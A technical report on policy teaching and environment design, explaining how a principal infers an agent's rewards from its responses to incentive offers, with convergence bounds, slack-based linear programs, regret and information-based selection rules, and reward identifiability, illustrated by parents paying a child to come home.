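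An approximate centroid is good enough. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala showed how to estimate it with a random walk inside the set, run until its position is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the set. The principal repeats the walk to collect a number of points proportional to |S|, then uses their average as its guess. With high probability, a flat cut through the average still removes a constant fraction k of the volume, though k is smaller than 1/e. The formula for the number of rounds is the same except that b is now 1/(1 − k). If k were 0.3, the limit for the 16-state example would be about 276 rounds instead of 214.

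Most of the computation goes into the sampling. According to Zhang and Parkes, collecting the points takes on the order of |S|^4 steps of the walk, and each step takes on the order of |S|² operations, so one guess takes on the order of |S|^6 operations. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the work by 64, and going from 16 states to 100 multiplies it by about 60,000. The principal must then solve a linear program to find an offer that goes with the guess, which takes little computation by comparison. The method is efficient in theory because the work grows only polynomially, but Zhang and Parkes doubt that it would scale to large state spaces. They prefer a heuristic based on slack, which solves one linear program per round. It has no comparable bound but took few rounds in their simulations.

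*Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* gives the same kind of result for a single target policy. Zhang and colleagues state conditions for logarithmic convergence and present a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves it with arbitrarily high probability.

### When the remaining set is thin

The volume argument in the workshop paper has a gap. It shows that after 214 rounds the remaining guesses have less volume than one cube, but a set can have very little volume and still be long. Suppose that two dimensions matter and the cleared cubes are squares with sides of 0.1, so each has an area of 0.01. If the remaining guesses form a strip 2 long and 0.001 wide, their area is only 0.002. The true reward function could be anywhere along the strip, and a refusal may clear only a short piece of it, so the principal may need several more rounds. The argument does not rule out such a strip,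 and a response that gives both an upper and a lower limit on some combination of rewards would produce one.

In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues close the gap by making sure that the remaining set always contains a box around the true parameters. They write ε for the side of this box, but ε already stands for the margin in value here, so this report uses w. They require the whole box of side w centred on the true parameters to lie inside the parameter space. They also require the agent's predicted decision to be the same throughout a box of side w around each guess, so that a refusal rules out the whole box.

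If the parameters that fit the agent's response form a convex set, a flat surface separates them from the refuted box. The principal moves this surface back towards the guess until the two almost touch, then discards only what lies behind the surface. The shift is just large enough to keep a box of side w around any point that a cut along the original surface would have kept. The true parameters are always such a point, so their box survives every cut.

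In the child's case, let w be 0.1. The parents guess x = 0.9 and offer 1, and the child refuses. The refusal proves that x is at least 1, but the parents rule out only values below 0.9, so that they keep the whole box around the true x. If the true x were exactly 1, that box would include a park worth 0.05 less and a home worth 0.05 more, which makes x = 0.9.

The rest is the centroid argument. The principal still cuts through the centroid, so each refusal removes at least 1/e of the volume. Let n be the number of unknown parameters and R the side of the smallest cube that contains the parameter space. The volume starts at no more than R^n, and it cannot fall below w^n, because the box around the truth is still there. So if every point in that box is a usable guess, the principal must succeed within

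1 + log_b((R/w)^n) rounds, with the logarithm rounded up.

If the agent has refused that many offers, the principal reports FAILURE, even though it still has guesses left. For the 16-state example, R is 2 and a margin of 0.01 in value corresponds to w = 2δ, which gives 216 rounds. The repair adds almost no rounds.

The centroid theorem gives the principal a weaker guarantee than the cube count does. It needs every point in the box of side w around the truth to be a usable guess, and a guess is usable only if the agent's decision would be the same throughout the guess's own box. This is certain to hold when the agent's true decision stays the same throughout a box of side 2w around the truth, since that box contains all the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore guarantee only what the principal could achieve with twice the robustness. In the child's case, an offer has to exceed x by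 0.1 to work throughout a box of side 0.1, and by 0.2 for a box of side 0.2. With a true x of 1.3 and a budget of 1.45, an offer of 1.4 works with the smaller box, so the cube count guarantees success. The centroid theorem does not, because it would need a budget of 1.5.

The conditions also limit the problems the theorem covers. If a child values the park at exactly Rmax, there is no room around the true reward, although the principal can avoid this by setting Rmax a little higher than it thinks necessary. The principal also needs a separation oracle, a procedure that finds the separating surface after each refusal. When the constraints are linear, a linear program does this.

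Convexity is harder to ensure. If a principal can use either of two changes to the environment but not both, the agents it could influence form the union of two sets. The centroid of that union may fall in the gap between them, where neither change would work and the principal has no guess to make. The same problem arises when the principal would accept any of several policies, each suited to a different group of possible agents. The set stays convex when there is a single target and the offers are added to rewards or costs, as in policy teaching and the example of the clerk's tasks. For the value-based problem of 2008, Zhang and Parkes prove only that the loop ends, using a cube-counting argument much like the one above.

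### Repeated tasks and lower bounds

The 2008 papers and the general paper of 2009 give only upper bounds, so they leave open whether a cleverer principal could need far fewer than |S| log_b(Rmax/δ) rounds. The number of possible responses doesn't rule this out. With 16 states and 5 actions, each response is one of about 1.5 × 10^11 policies, so four responses could in principle distinguish all 5 × 10^42 cubes. Whether a principal can get such informative responses depends on what it is allowed to change.

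In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a related problem in which a machine acts on behalf of a human over a series of tasks. The human's unknown rewards stay the same across tasks, and each task adds its own known rewards, just as an incentive offer adds to an agent's rewards. The machine observes the human as the principal observes the agent, but it wants to do what the human would have done, not change the human's behaviour.

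If the machine may design the tasks, it can learn all the human's rewards to within an error ε after on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. Amin and colleagues construct a world in which the human has two choices in every state: to stay there forever or to move to a reference state whose reward is 0. The machine adds a known amount to each state's reward and sees where the human stays. This shows, for every state at once, whether the human's own reward exceeds a certain number, so the machine can halve the interval for each reward in parallel. To learn rewards between −1 and 1 with an error no larger than the δ of the 16-state example, it needs nine demonstrations, and it would need the same number for a thousand states.

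A principal in policy teaching cannot give the agent a simple choice in every state because the transitions are fixed, and the budget limits the offers the principal can test. The ban on fines is a smaller obstacle. The principal can add the same amount to the offer in every state, which makes all the offers positive without changing the agent's choices, but this uses up the budget.

Amin and colleagues then take the choice of tasks away from the machine. Something else, which they call nature, picks them and may pick them as awkwardly as possible. The machine proposes a policy for each task, and the human demonstrates the right one only if the proposal is worse by more than ε. Each such demonstration counts as a mistake. The machine keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every reward function still possible, and acts on the one at its centre. After a mistake it cuts the ellipsoid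 through the centre and encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller ellipsoid. The number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

where log is the natural logarithm and d is the number of unknown rewards, one fewer than the number of states because the reference state's reward is 0.

With 16 states and a tolerated loss of 0.01 per step, this comes to about 3,500, many times more than the centroid limit. The centre of an ellipsoid is easy to compute, but each mistake shrinks the volume only by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d + 1))), about 3% for 15 unknown rewards, whereas a cut through the true centroid removes 37%. The proof has the same difficulty as the 2008 volume argument, and the tolerance ε resolves it. Because the human stays silent about small losses, any correction shows that the true reward function lies well away from the cut, so the cuts never remove a box around it with sides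 of ε.

Amin and colleagues also prove a lower bound close in form to the centroid limit. Nature tests one state's reward at a time and sets the task's own reward so that, given everything the machine has learned, the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Any machine therefore errs half the time. One pass through all d rewards causes d/2 mistakes on average and halves the uncertainty about each reward, and nature can make about log(1/ε) passes before the uncertainty is too small to matter. So every method makes on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, roughly 50 in the example. Markov decision processes with only two actions are enough to produce this worst case.

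The centroid limit for policy teaching also grows with the number of states times the logarithm of the precision, but this match does not prove that the centroid rule is optimal, because the lower bound assumes that nature chooses the questions. In policy teaching, the principal chooses them within its budget and can stop as soon as one offer works. This is closer to a third case that Amin and colleagues consider, in which the environment is fixed and the machine chooses only the added rewards. They show that some sequence of about d² log(d/ε) choices identifies the human's rewards, with an error that depends on how much the available policies differ in the share of time the human spends in each state. If the policies do not differ in this way, the human's choices reveal nothing about the rewards. The result includes neither a budget nor a target policy, so the minimum number of rounds for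 policy teaching remains unknown.

All these limits assume the principal sees whole policies, or at least how much time the agent spends in each state. When the human shows the machine only single walks through the states, the mistake limit of Amin and colleagues grows by a factor of about 1/ε², or 10,000 when ε is 0.01.

Without a margin, the number of rounds needed may have no limit. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) deals with a principal that faces a series of agents of different types, in an order it cannot predict, and pays them to choose one option over another. If the principal does not know how the types respond, every method can lose an amount proportional to the number of rounds, compared with the best fixed offer. The proof uses two types and three options, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the principal. The best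 offer is an exact amount Δ, between 0.7 and 0.71, for choosing the first option. The example depends on ties, which one type breaks in favour of the first option and the other in favour of the second. Any lower or higher offer brings the principal at most 0.3 per round on average, so it loses a constant amount every time it misses Δ, and no finite number of responses is enough to determine Δ exactly.

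The margin rules out this case in policy teaching, because if an offer makes the desired policy better for the agent than every alternative by ε, a range of nearby offers also works.

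## Choosing which incentive to offer next

After guessing the agent's rewards, the principal can usually choose among several offers. If the parents guess that x, the child's preference for the park over home, is 1, they can offer anything from 1.1 up to their budget of 2. If the child refuses 1.1, the parents learn that x is at least 1.1 and can still offer more, but if the child refuses 2, no offer within their budget will work. The centroid rule chooses the guess but not the offer, and finding the centroid takes too much computation when there are many states. Zhang and Parkes therefore propose a linear program that chooses the guess and the offer together, so that a refusal rules out a large region of possible rewards.

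### What makes a refusal informative

The slack of a constraint is the amount by which a reward function satisfies it. When the slack is large, the agent clearly prefers one policy to the others, and its rewards can change a good deal before its optimal policy does.

On the target's side, slack is the margin by which the target policy beats every alternative under the offer, if the guess is right. The loop requires a margin of at least ε, but the principal can aim for more. If the Q values differ by at least β instead of ε, a refusal rules out every reward function within β(1 − γ)/(2γ) of the guess. These reward functions form a cube with one dimension per state, so with 16 states, a tenfold increase in β multiplies the cube's volume by 10^16.

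The guess should lie well inside the constraints implied by the agent's earlier behaviour. A large cube is of little use if most of it lies outside the consistent set, because the principal has already ruled out those rewards. For example, if the guess puts every reward at Rmax, only half of the cube's width in each dimension lies within the bounds. With 16 states, that leaves 1/65,536 of its volume within the bounds.

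These aims draw on the same budget. The stronger the parents assume the liking for the park to be, the more of the offer goes to overcoming it and the less is left as a margin.

### The two-sided slack program

Zhang and Parkes combine the two aims in a single variable β, the smallest slack over all the constraints on both sides. In each round, the principal solves

maximise β − λ Σ α(s), summed over all states s,

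subject to

((P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^-1 R)[s] ≥ β for the agent's original policy π,

((P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)^-1 (R + Δ̂))[s] ≥ β for every earlier response π′ and the offer Δ̂ that produced it,

((P_πT − P_a)(I − γP_πT)^-1 R_T)[s] ≥ β for the target policy π_T,

α(s) ≥ R(s) and α(s) ≥ −R(s) for every state s,

β ≥ 0,

and everything already on the loop's list, namely R_T = R + Δ, the bounds on the rewards, the margin ε for the target policy and the conditions for an admissible offer. The first three lines hold for each state s and action a. The unknowns are R, Δ, R_T, α and β, and their best values give the next guess and the next offer.

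The variables α(s) measure the size of the guessed rewards. Each must be at least as large as both R(s) and −R(s), and the objective penalizes larger values, so α(s) equals the absolute value of R(s). The constant λ sets the size of this penalty. Without the penalty, the program could increase the slack on the agent's side just by scaling up the guess. In Zhang and Parkes's value-based paper, λ also expresses a preference for simpler rewards.

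Zhang and Parkes write the slack constraints for all actions, but the principal has to leave out those that don't involve a real choice. Comparing an action with itself gives 0 ≥ β, which would hold β at 0. The same happens in any state where two actions lead to the same place, as they do once the child is home for good.

In round t, the program covers t + 1 policies: the original one, t − 1 responses and the target. Each has about one constraint per state and action, and each constraint appears once with β and once in the loop's own list, for a total of about 2t|S||A|. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 2,000 constraints by the tenth round, which a standard solver handles easily. Many of them are redundant because β is never negative, so the versions with β already imply the loop's constraints on the agent's past behaviour. The target's constraints with ε are still needed.

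### One round for the child, at full price

Suppose the child makes a single choice after school, the true x is 1.3 and the budget is 2. The constraints compare the values of next states. The slack is 2p − 2h = 2x on the agent's side and 2(h + d) − 2p = 2(d − x) on the target's side, where d is the offer for each step at home. A larger offer increases the second slack without reducing the first, so the program sets d to the whole budget, 2. The smaller of 2x and 2(2 − x) is greatest at x = 1, where both equal 2, so the parents guess x = 1 and offer 2. Home is then worth 1.5 a step to the child and the park is worth 0.8, so the child comes home in the first round.

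The parents have saved a round compared with halving the interval, but they pay 2 when anything above 1.3 would have been enough. They also know less about the child, because they have learned only that x is at most 2, which they already knew from the reward bounds.

If the budget is 1.2, the program guesses x = 0.6 and offers 1.2, and the child's refusal leads straight to FAILURE. With a budget of 5, the program offers more than it needs to. It guesses x = 2, the largest value the bounds allow, and must then offer at least 4 to get as much slack for the target policy as for the agent's past choices. An offer of 2.1 would bring home any child whose rewards lie within the bounds. The rule counts the distance to the agent's past choices and to the target policy, but not to the bounds on the rewards, so the extra incentive only guards against rewards that the bounds already rule out.

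The penalty λ has to be small. The smallest rewards that differ by x have absolute values that add up to x, such as x for the park and 0 for home. Below the peak, raising the guess by 0.1 therefore adds 0.2 to β and 0.1λ to the total penalty. If λ is greater than 2, the best guess is that the child is indifferent to everything, so β is 0 and the program has no basis for choosing between offers.

The program treats spending only as a limit. Zhang (2012) says in his doctoral dissertation, *Computational Environment Design*, that policy teaching aims to induce the desired policy quickly and that cost is a secondary objective. Whether that suits the parents depends on how long they will go on paying. Suppose that each round in which the child comes home is worth w to them, and that they keep the first offer that works. The whole-budget offer brings them w − 2 in every round. Halving the interval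 brings nothing in the first round, when the child stays in the park and collects no payment, and w − 1.5 in every later round. Over n rounds, the whole-budget offer is better only if w is more than 1.5 + 0.5n. Over ten rounds, each return would have to be worth more than 6.5, over three times the parents' budget.

### Dividing the budget between two places

The program has more options to compare when the budget can be spent in different places, as in the example of the child who can get home either by the road or through the park. The child gets a reward r once for taking the road, p for each step in the park and h for each step at home. The parents offer a for taking the road and d for each step at home. With discounting, the expected spending on the target policy is (a + d)/2, so a budget of 1.05 limits a + d to 2.1.

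Let u be p − h, the child's preference for the park over home, and let v be p − r, the preference for the park over the road. At first the child goes to the park and stays. The slack is 2u for staying there instead of leaving, and u + v for choosing the park over the road at school. The target policy is to take the road and, if ever in the park, to leave it for home. Its slacks are a − v at school and d − u in the park. Since a and d add up to at most 2.1, these two slacks add up to at most 2.1 − (u + v). Each of them must be at least β, and so must u + v, so 3β is at most 2.1. The largest possible β is therefore 0.7.

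Several guesses reach 0.7, including u = 0.6 with v = 0.1. With the penalty on large rewards, the best guess is u = v = 0.35, which needs a reward of only 0.35 for the park and 0 for the road and home. The parents then offer 1.05 for the road and 1.05 for each step at home.

Suppose the child's true rewards are 0.8 for the park, 0.5 for home and −0.6 for the road, so u is 0.3 and v is 1.4. Under the offer, the child no longer wants to stay in the park but still prefers walking through it to taking the road. This response adds two slacks to the next program, v − 1.05 at school and 1.05 − u in the park. The best β is now 0.3. The parents guess u = 0.15 and v = 1.35 and move most of the money to the road. The child then takes the road home.

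| Round | Guess of u | Guess of v | β | Offer for the road | Offer per step at home | Child's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 1.05 | through the park, then home |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.45 | road, then home |

Both offers used the whole budget, so the child refused the first because of how it divided the money. For the second offer, about 0.85 would have been enough for this child. β typically falls, as it does here from 0.7 to 0.3, because each response adds constraints and the room between them shrinks.

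### What the rule does not guarantee

With the slack rule, the loop still ends and a result of FAILURE is still correct, but the number of rounds has no limit like the one for the centroid, as Zhang acknowledges.

The reason is that β depends only on the tightest constraints. Suppose the remaining guesses form a strip 2 long and 0.1 wide. A circle of diameter 0.1 fits anywhere along it, so a guess near one end has as much slack as a guess in the middle. If the guess is near one end, the agent refuses, and the new constraint cuts straight across the strip just past the circle, the refusal removes about 5% of the area. A cut through the centroid would remove at least 37%. The penalty on large rewards can make this worse by drawing the guess towards whichever end has the smaller rewards.

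A principal that wants both properties could use the centroid as its guess and then choose the offer with the most slack in favor of the target policy. The centroid guarantee would still hold, because it covers any admissible offer that would work if the guess were correct. When the parents used the centroid rule in the previous section, they first guessed x = 2/3 and offered barely more than that. If they had kept the guess but offered 2, the child would have come home at once.

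### The simulated walk home

In their value-based paper, Zhang and Parkes tested four selection rules on a simulated child walking home from school across a grid. The child can move in any compass direction or stay put. Without incentives, the child in their illustration walks to the park and stays there. They drew the child's reward at random, between 0.5 and 1.5 for the park and between 1 and 2 for home. They also drew the value to the parents at random, between −1.5 and −0.5 for the park and between 2 and 4 for home. Some grids had the same reward on every stretch of road, some had random road rewards, and in others every reward was random. They set the budget so that the parents could get the child to come home after a stop at the park, but rarely to come straight home.

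The parents in this experiment have no fixed target and look for whichever policy is worth most to them. This takes a mixed integer program instead of a linear one, and the slack rule now works in three steps. It first picks the guess of the agent's rewards with the most slack on the agent's side. It then finds the most valuable policy that the budget can induce in an agent with those rewards, and finally the offer that induces a policy of that value with the most slack. Separating the steps has a drawback that the single β avoids. In the one-choice example with a budget of 2 and a margin of 0.1, the first step alone would guess x = 1.9, the most extreme child that the parents could still win over, and leave a slack of only 0.1 in Q value for the target. The offer would still be 2 because there is only one place to put the money, but with several places such a guess leaves little to spread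 among them.

The four rules combine two choices. The parents pick the guess either for its slack on the agent's side or for the value of the best policy it would let them induce. They then either maximise the slack on the target's side or skip that step. Zhang and Parkes tested the rules on grids of 6 to 16 states, averaged the results over ten instances, and stopped a run after 50 rounds if it had not finished.

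| How the parents pick the guess | Maximise the target's slack? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most slack on the agent's side | yes | fewest rounds, averaging under 7 at every size |
| Most valuable policy | yes | also effective |
| Most slack on the agent's side | no | averaged under 15 on the larger grids |
| Most valuable policy | no | poor on the smaller grids, averaged under 15 on the larger ones |

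Under the optimistic rule, the parents assume their child is the one who would give them the best outcome and offer just enough for that child, much like the parents who always guess the smallest possible x and raise their offer by 0.1 at a time. Zhang and Parkes attribute the rule's poor results on small grids to offers that neither induced a good policy nor ruled out much early on. The same guesses did well when the parents offered more than the minimum, partly because the search ends as soon as they have found the best policy and ruled out anything better.

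If Zhang and Parkes counted a stopped run as 50 rounds, an average under 7 means that at most one of the ten runs at each size reached the cap, since two would bring the average to at least 10. With an average under 15, up to two runs could have reached it, so the averages for the weaker rules may include some searches that were far from finished.

The parents in this experiment have to keep searching after an offer works, so a fixed target could well take fewer rounds. It could also take more when the target is out of reach, because the principal then has to refute every remaining guess. The experiment does not separate these cases.

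### The advertising network

The evidence for a fixed target comes from a simulated advertising network. In an example from Zhang's dissertation, an advertiser wants a publisher to arrange the hyperlinks on its website in a particular way, and an advertising network could get the publisher to do this by offering it a share of the network's revenue. Zhang and Parkes report in a footnote to the workshop paper that the two-sided slack program needed around 10 rounds on average for decision processes with up to 100 states, but they omit the experimental section for lack of space. In *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, Zhang and colleagues use the advertising network again and report that their selection rules, which they describe as practical linear programs, were effective.

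Ten rounds for 100 states is far below any of the worst-case limits. With the walk-home values of γ and ε, and rewards between −1 and 1, the centroid limit would be about 1,340 rounds. The result is consistent with the limits because they cover every possible agent, including one whose rewards make each offer fail in turn, while a simulation draws its agents at random. Random agents may also be easy to influence, if many different offers induce the target policy in them.

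Both simulations satisfy all the method's assumptions. The simulated child and publisher plan perfectly and never change their tastes, and the principal knows exactly how actions lead from state to state. Neither published result compares the slack rule with the centroid rule, or the cost of the successful offers with that of the cheapest ones that would have worked. The walk-home averages come from ten instances per size, with no measure of spread, so they can show that one rule is much better than another but not that it is slightly better.

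Zhang later used the same general framework with real people, though with a much simpler way of choosing experiments. His dissertation describes an image-labelling task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small jobs for pay. The designer chose how many images and labels to ask for in each job and how much to pay. Zhang ran a set of designs in one batch, rather than choosing each experiment based on the last, then fitted models of the workers' output to the results and optimised the design. For the same budget and rate of pay, the optimised designs produced significantly more good labels than the baseline designs. Workers' completion times varied a lot even under the same design, which would cause problems for a method that discards every reward function inconsistent with a single observation.

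### Choosing offers by regret

The slack rule counts an offer that is too high as a complete success, whereas a rule based on regret would penalise the excess. Regret is the difference between what the principal gets and what it would have got had it known the agent's rewards. The minimax-regret choice is the offer that minimises the worst-case regret. Zhang and Parkes mention minimising maximum regret as a possible property of a good selection rule, but their program is not designed to do this.

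Suppose the child's parents must settle on one offer, the child's return is worth 3 to them, and they know only that x lies between 0 and 2. If they offer 2, the worst case is a child with x close to 0, who would have come home for almost nothing, and their regret is 2. If they offer 1.5, their regret with the same child is 1.5. If x is just above 1.5, the child refuses that offer, and the parents miss a gain of nearly 1.5 that a slightly larger offer would have secured. Every other offer has a worst-case regret above 1.5, so 1.5 is the minimax-regret offer. When the child's return is worth 4 or more, the minimax-regret offer is the whole budget of 2, as under the slack rule. The two rules differ when the behaviour is worth little compared with the payment it may require.

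*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, 2009) applies this criterion to a machine that has to find a good policy for a user whose rewards it knows only within limits. The machine computes the policy with the smallest maximum regret, then asks whether the reward for a particular state and action is above a certain number. It stops once the remaining regret is small enough, so it asks little about rewards that hardly affect the decision. The method relies on the kind of direct questions that Zhang and Parkes rejected. A principal could use the same criterion to choose offers instead of questions, but it would then have to minimise regret over the agent's possible responses, and each response is a whole policy instead of a yes or no.

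### Choosing offers by information

A Bayesian principal assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions and can choose the offer it expects to learn the most from. If every x between 0 and 2 is equally likely, an offer of 1 has an even chance of acceptance, so the child's response gives one bit of information, the most that a yes or no can give. The slack rule instead offers 2, which is certain to be accepted and so gives no information. In this rule, "informative" refers only to what a refusal would reveal, even if no refusal ever comes.

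The Bayesian answer also depends on the starting probabilities. If every pair of rewards p and h in the parents' triangle is equally likely, small differences between p and h are more likely than large ones. Half of the triangle's area lies below x = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, so that is the most informative offer. The slack rule needs no probabilities, which helps when the principal has no good basis for choosing them. In the value-based paper, Zhang and Parkes list a Bayesian version as future work because it would represent the principal's uncertainty more precisely.

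A principal that only wants the target policy should try to learn what helps it get that policy, not as much as possible about the rewards. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner et al., 2021) addresses a similar problem, in which a machine learns a reward function from an expert in order to act on it. The machine considers the policies that might be best and asks the question it expects to reveal the most about the difference in return between them. It ignores uncertainty that would not change its choice of policy. By the same principle, the parents with a budget of 2 would have nothing to find out about the child, since offering the whole budget works for every x below 2. With a budget of 1.2, they would only need to know whether x is below 1.2, and offering 1.2 would tell them.

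Evan Ellis and colleagues generalise the idea in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) by choosing questions that distinguish reward functions only when these lead to different behaviour, such as a different ranking of the options. A child with 0.9 for the park and −0.4 for home and a child with 0.3 for the park and −1 for home both have an x of 1.3. They respond in the same way to every offer for home, so such a rule would not choose questions to tell them apart. The loop for a fixed target ignores more differences, and never separates a child with x = 0.4 from one with x = 1.3 if both come home for 2.

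Both methods also depend on direct questions. Lindner and colleagues ask an expert to judge states or to compare paths through them, and Ellis and colleagues ask people which of two behaviours they prefer. Their way of scoring questions could in principle be used to score offers, but it would take much more computation. To score one offer, the principal has to predict how the agent would respond under each candidate reward function, and each prediction means solving the agent's decision process. With 1,000 candidates and 200 possible offers, that is 200,000 decision processes in every round. The slack program avoids this computation because it only needs an offer that would work if the guessed reward function were correct. The principal then learns from the agent's actual response.

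## What the agent's responses cannot reveal

The parents stop making offers once the child comes home, though they still do not know what the park and home are worth to the child. They could learn more by making more offers, but never everything. Not knowing does no harm while the child faces the same choices, but if the way home changes, an offer based on what they have learned may fail.

### Many rewards fit one policy

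Before the first offer, the child's behaviour is consistent with a reward of 0 in every state, and with any positive multiple of the child's true rewards. A reward of 0 in every state is also consistent with every other policy in every environment.

Shifting the rewards also leaves the child's choices unchanged, because adding a constant c to the reward in every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every plan, which is 2c for the child. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard both scaling and shifting as differences in notation. To remove these differences, they subtract the smallest reward from every reward and divide by the gap between the largest and the smallest, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They prove that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment exactly when they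 agree after this step.

Even after this step, many different reward functions fit the same policy in a single environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps a square y on the way has a smaller one. The observer can find out which is true by moving the walls.

If rewards can depend on the agent's moves as well as its state, potential-based shaping can also change them without changing the agent's responses. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this method in 1999. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, the discounted added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every plan. Suppose Φ is 1 for the park and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.5, the child gets an extra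 0.5 for walking into the park and 0.5 less for each later step there. The later losses have a discounted sum of 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 0.5, which cancels the gain. A child who is thrilled to arrive and slightly bored afterwards therefore responds to every offer like a child with steady feelings. Shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transitions are, so changing the child's route would not reveal the difference either.

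Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much a single policy leaves undetermined about the reward function. Their agent takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often, and its rewards may depend on both state and action. With 16 states and 5 actions, there are 80 unknown rewards. The policy gives four independent probabilities for each state, or 64 in all, so 16 numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues show that these can be taken to be the agent's values, one per state. For any choice of values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent takes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

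### How offers recover the scale

Unlike a machine that copies an expert, the principal needs the scale of the rewards, because it has to know how much to pay.

The policy the agent follows without incentives gives the constraints M R ≥ 0, where M is a matrix the principal can calculate. If R satisfies them, so does 10R. Once the principal has made an offer Δ̂, the constraints become M(R + Δ̂) ≥ 0, or M R ≥ −M Δ̂. The right-hand side is known and does not scale with R.

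Suppose one child gets a reward of 0.8 at the park and −0.5 at home, and another gets 0.08 and −0.05. Both go to the park when nobody pays them. If the parents offer 1 for each step at home, the child with the smaller rewards comes home and the other stays in the park. A refusal also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because a child who cared only about the payment would come home.

The child's acceptance rules out only large rewards. If the child had come home for the parents' first offer, the zero reward would still fit everything they had seen. The parents need both a refusal and an acceptance to bound the scale of the reward from below and above. In the run with a budget of 2, the child refused 1 and accepted 1.5, so the parents know x, the difference between the park and home, to within a factor of 1.5. They know it in the units of the offer, such as hours of television, which is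 all they need to set the offer.

### What no offer can show

If the parents could offer any amount in any state, they could tell apart two children with reward functions R and R′ unless every policy is equally good under D = R′ − R. When some policies are better than others under D, the parents can offer −(R + R′)/2. The child with R then plans with −D/2 and the child with R′ plans with D/2, so the best policies for one are the worst for the other, and the children behave differently. If every policy is equally good under D, adding D to R increases the value of every policy by the same amount, so the children respond alike to every offer.

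So payments can separate two reward functions exactly when some policies are better than others under the difference between the two functions. For children with x = 1 and x = 1.5, this offer amounts to 1.25 for home, but any offer between 1 and 1.5 would also separate them. The parents can remove any fines from the offer by adding the same sum in every state.

Offers cost money, so a limited budget leaves some differences between children undetectable. With a budget of 1.2, the parents cannot tell a child with x = 1.3 from one with x = 1.9, because both refuse every offer the parents can afford. Telling them apart would take an offer between 1.3 and 1.9, which would bring only the first child home.

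Cao and colleagues give a simple test for the reward differences that even an unlimited budget would leave hidden. They call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When each action leads to a definite next state and rewards depend only on the state, they prove that the observer can find the rewards up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Their proof concerns an agent that randomises, but the same differences stay hidden with a perfectly consistent agent that receives offers of every size. In both cases, the hidden differences are shifts in the rewards that change every policy's value by the same amount.

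The child can go from school to either the park or home, so the park and home are linked. School is linked to neither, because the child never goes back there. The parents can therefore add any one number to the rewards for both the park and home, and any other number to the reward for school, without contradicting any of the child's responses.

On the value-based paper's walking-home grid, the child can stay put or step to a neighbouring square, so a parent with enough money can learn everything about the child's rewards except a constant. The parent could learn less if the child's days alternated strictly between afternoon places and evening places. For example, at γ = 0.5, the parent could not detect a change that added 1 to the reward for every afternoon place and subtracted 2 from the reward for every evening place, because the two would cancel out.

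### Two children with the same responses

Suppose Anna loves the park and slightly dislikes home, with rewards of 1 and −0.3, while Ben slightly likes the park and strongly dislikes home, with rewards of 0.3 and −1. Both have x = 1.3, so both will come home for any offer above 1.3, and they will always give the same answers to the same offers.

Now suppose roadworks close the direct way home, so the child has to spend one step on a road and reaches home a step later. The parents know that the step on the road is worth 0 to the child. Going to the park is still worth 2p from the next step onward. Taking the road is worth 0 on that step and then half of 2(h + d), for a total of h + d, where d is the offer for each step at home. The child takes the road if d is greater than 2p − h.

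| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the park, p | 1 | 0.3 |
| Reward for home, h | −0.3 | −1 |
| Payment per step at home, direct way | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Payment per step at home, by the road | 2.3 | 1.6 |

An offer of 2 would have brought both children home by the direct way. With the road in between, it brings home only Ben, because each child must now give up a step in the park, worth 1 to Anna but only 0.3 to Ben, for a step on the road.

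Anna and Ben are the extreme cases. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so a child with x = 1.3 must have a p between 0.3 and 1. The payment for the road, 2p − h, equals p + x, so it can be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3. In the run that ended after two rounds, the parents knew only that x was between 1 and 1.5, so the payment could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5.

In this example, the parents can still make an offer that works for every child who fits the evidence. Payments start a step later on the new route, so an offer of d costs only 0.5d in discounted spending. An offer just above 2.5 is enough for every such child and costs about 1.25, which is within the parents' budget of 2. If the child is Ben, they spend about 0.45 more than they need to. With a budget of 1, they could offer at most 2 a step, which would persuade Ben but not Anna, and they could not tell from what they had learned on the old route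 which kind of child they had.

### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, when an observer uses what they have learned about the rewards to compute something else, ambiguity about the rewards is harmless if any two reward functions that produce the same observations also produce the same result.

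The parents observe only the child's responses to offers on the direct way home. The offers that work there depend only on x, so the same offers work for Anna and Ben. The offers that work on the road depend on 2p − h, which differs between the two children. Skalse and colleagues also show that if a quantity is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is anything computed from it alone. Even parents who knew x exactly could not calculate 2p − h from it.

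Adding the same constant to every reward still doesn't change the payment after the roadworks. If the road had an unknown reward r, the payment would be 2p − h − r, and a constant added to p, h and r would cancel.

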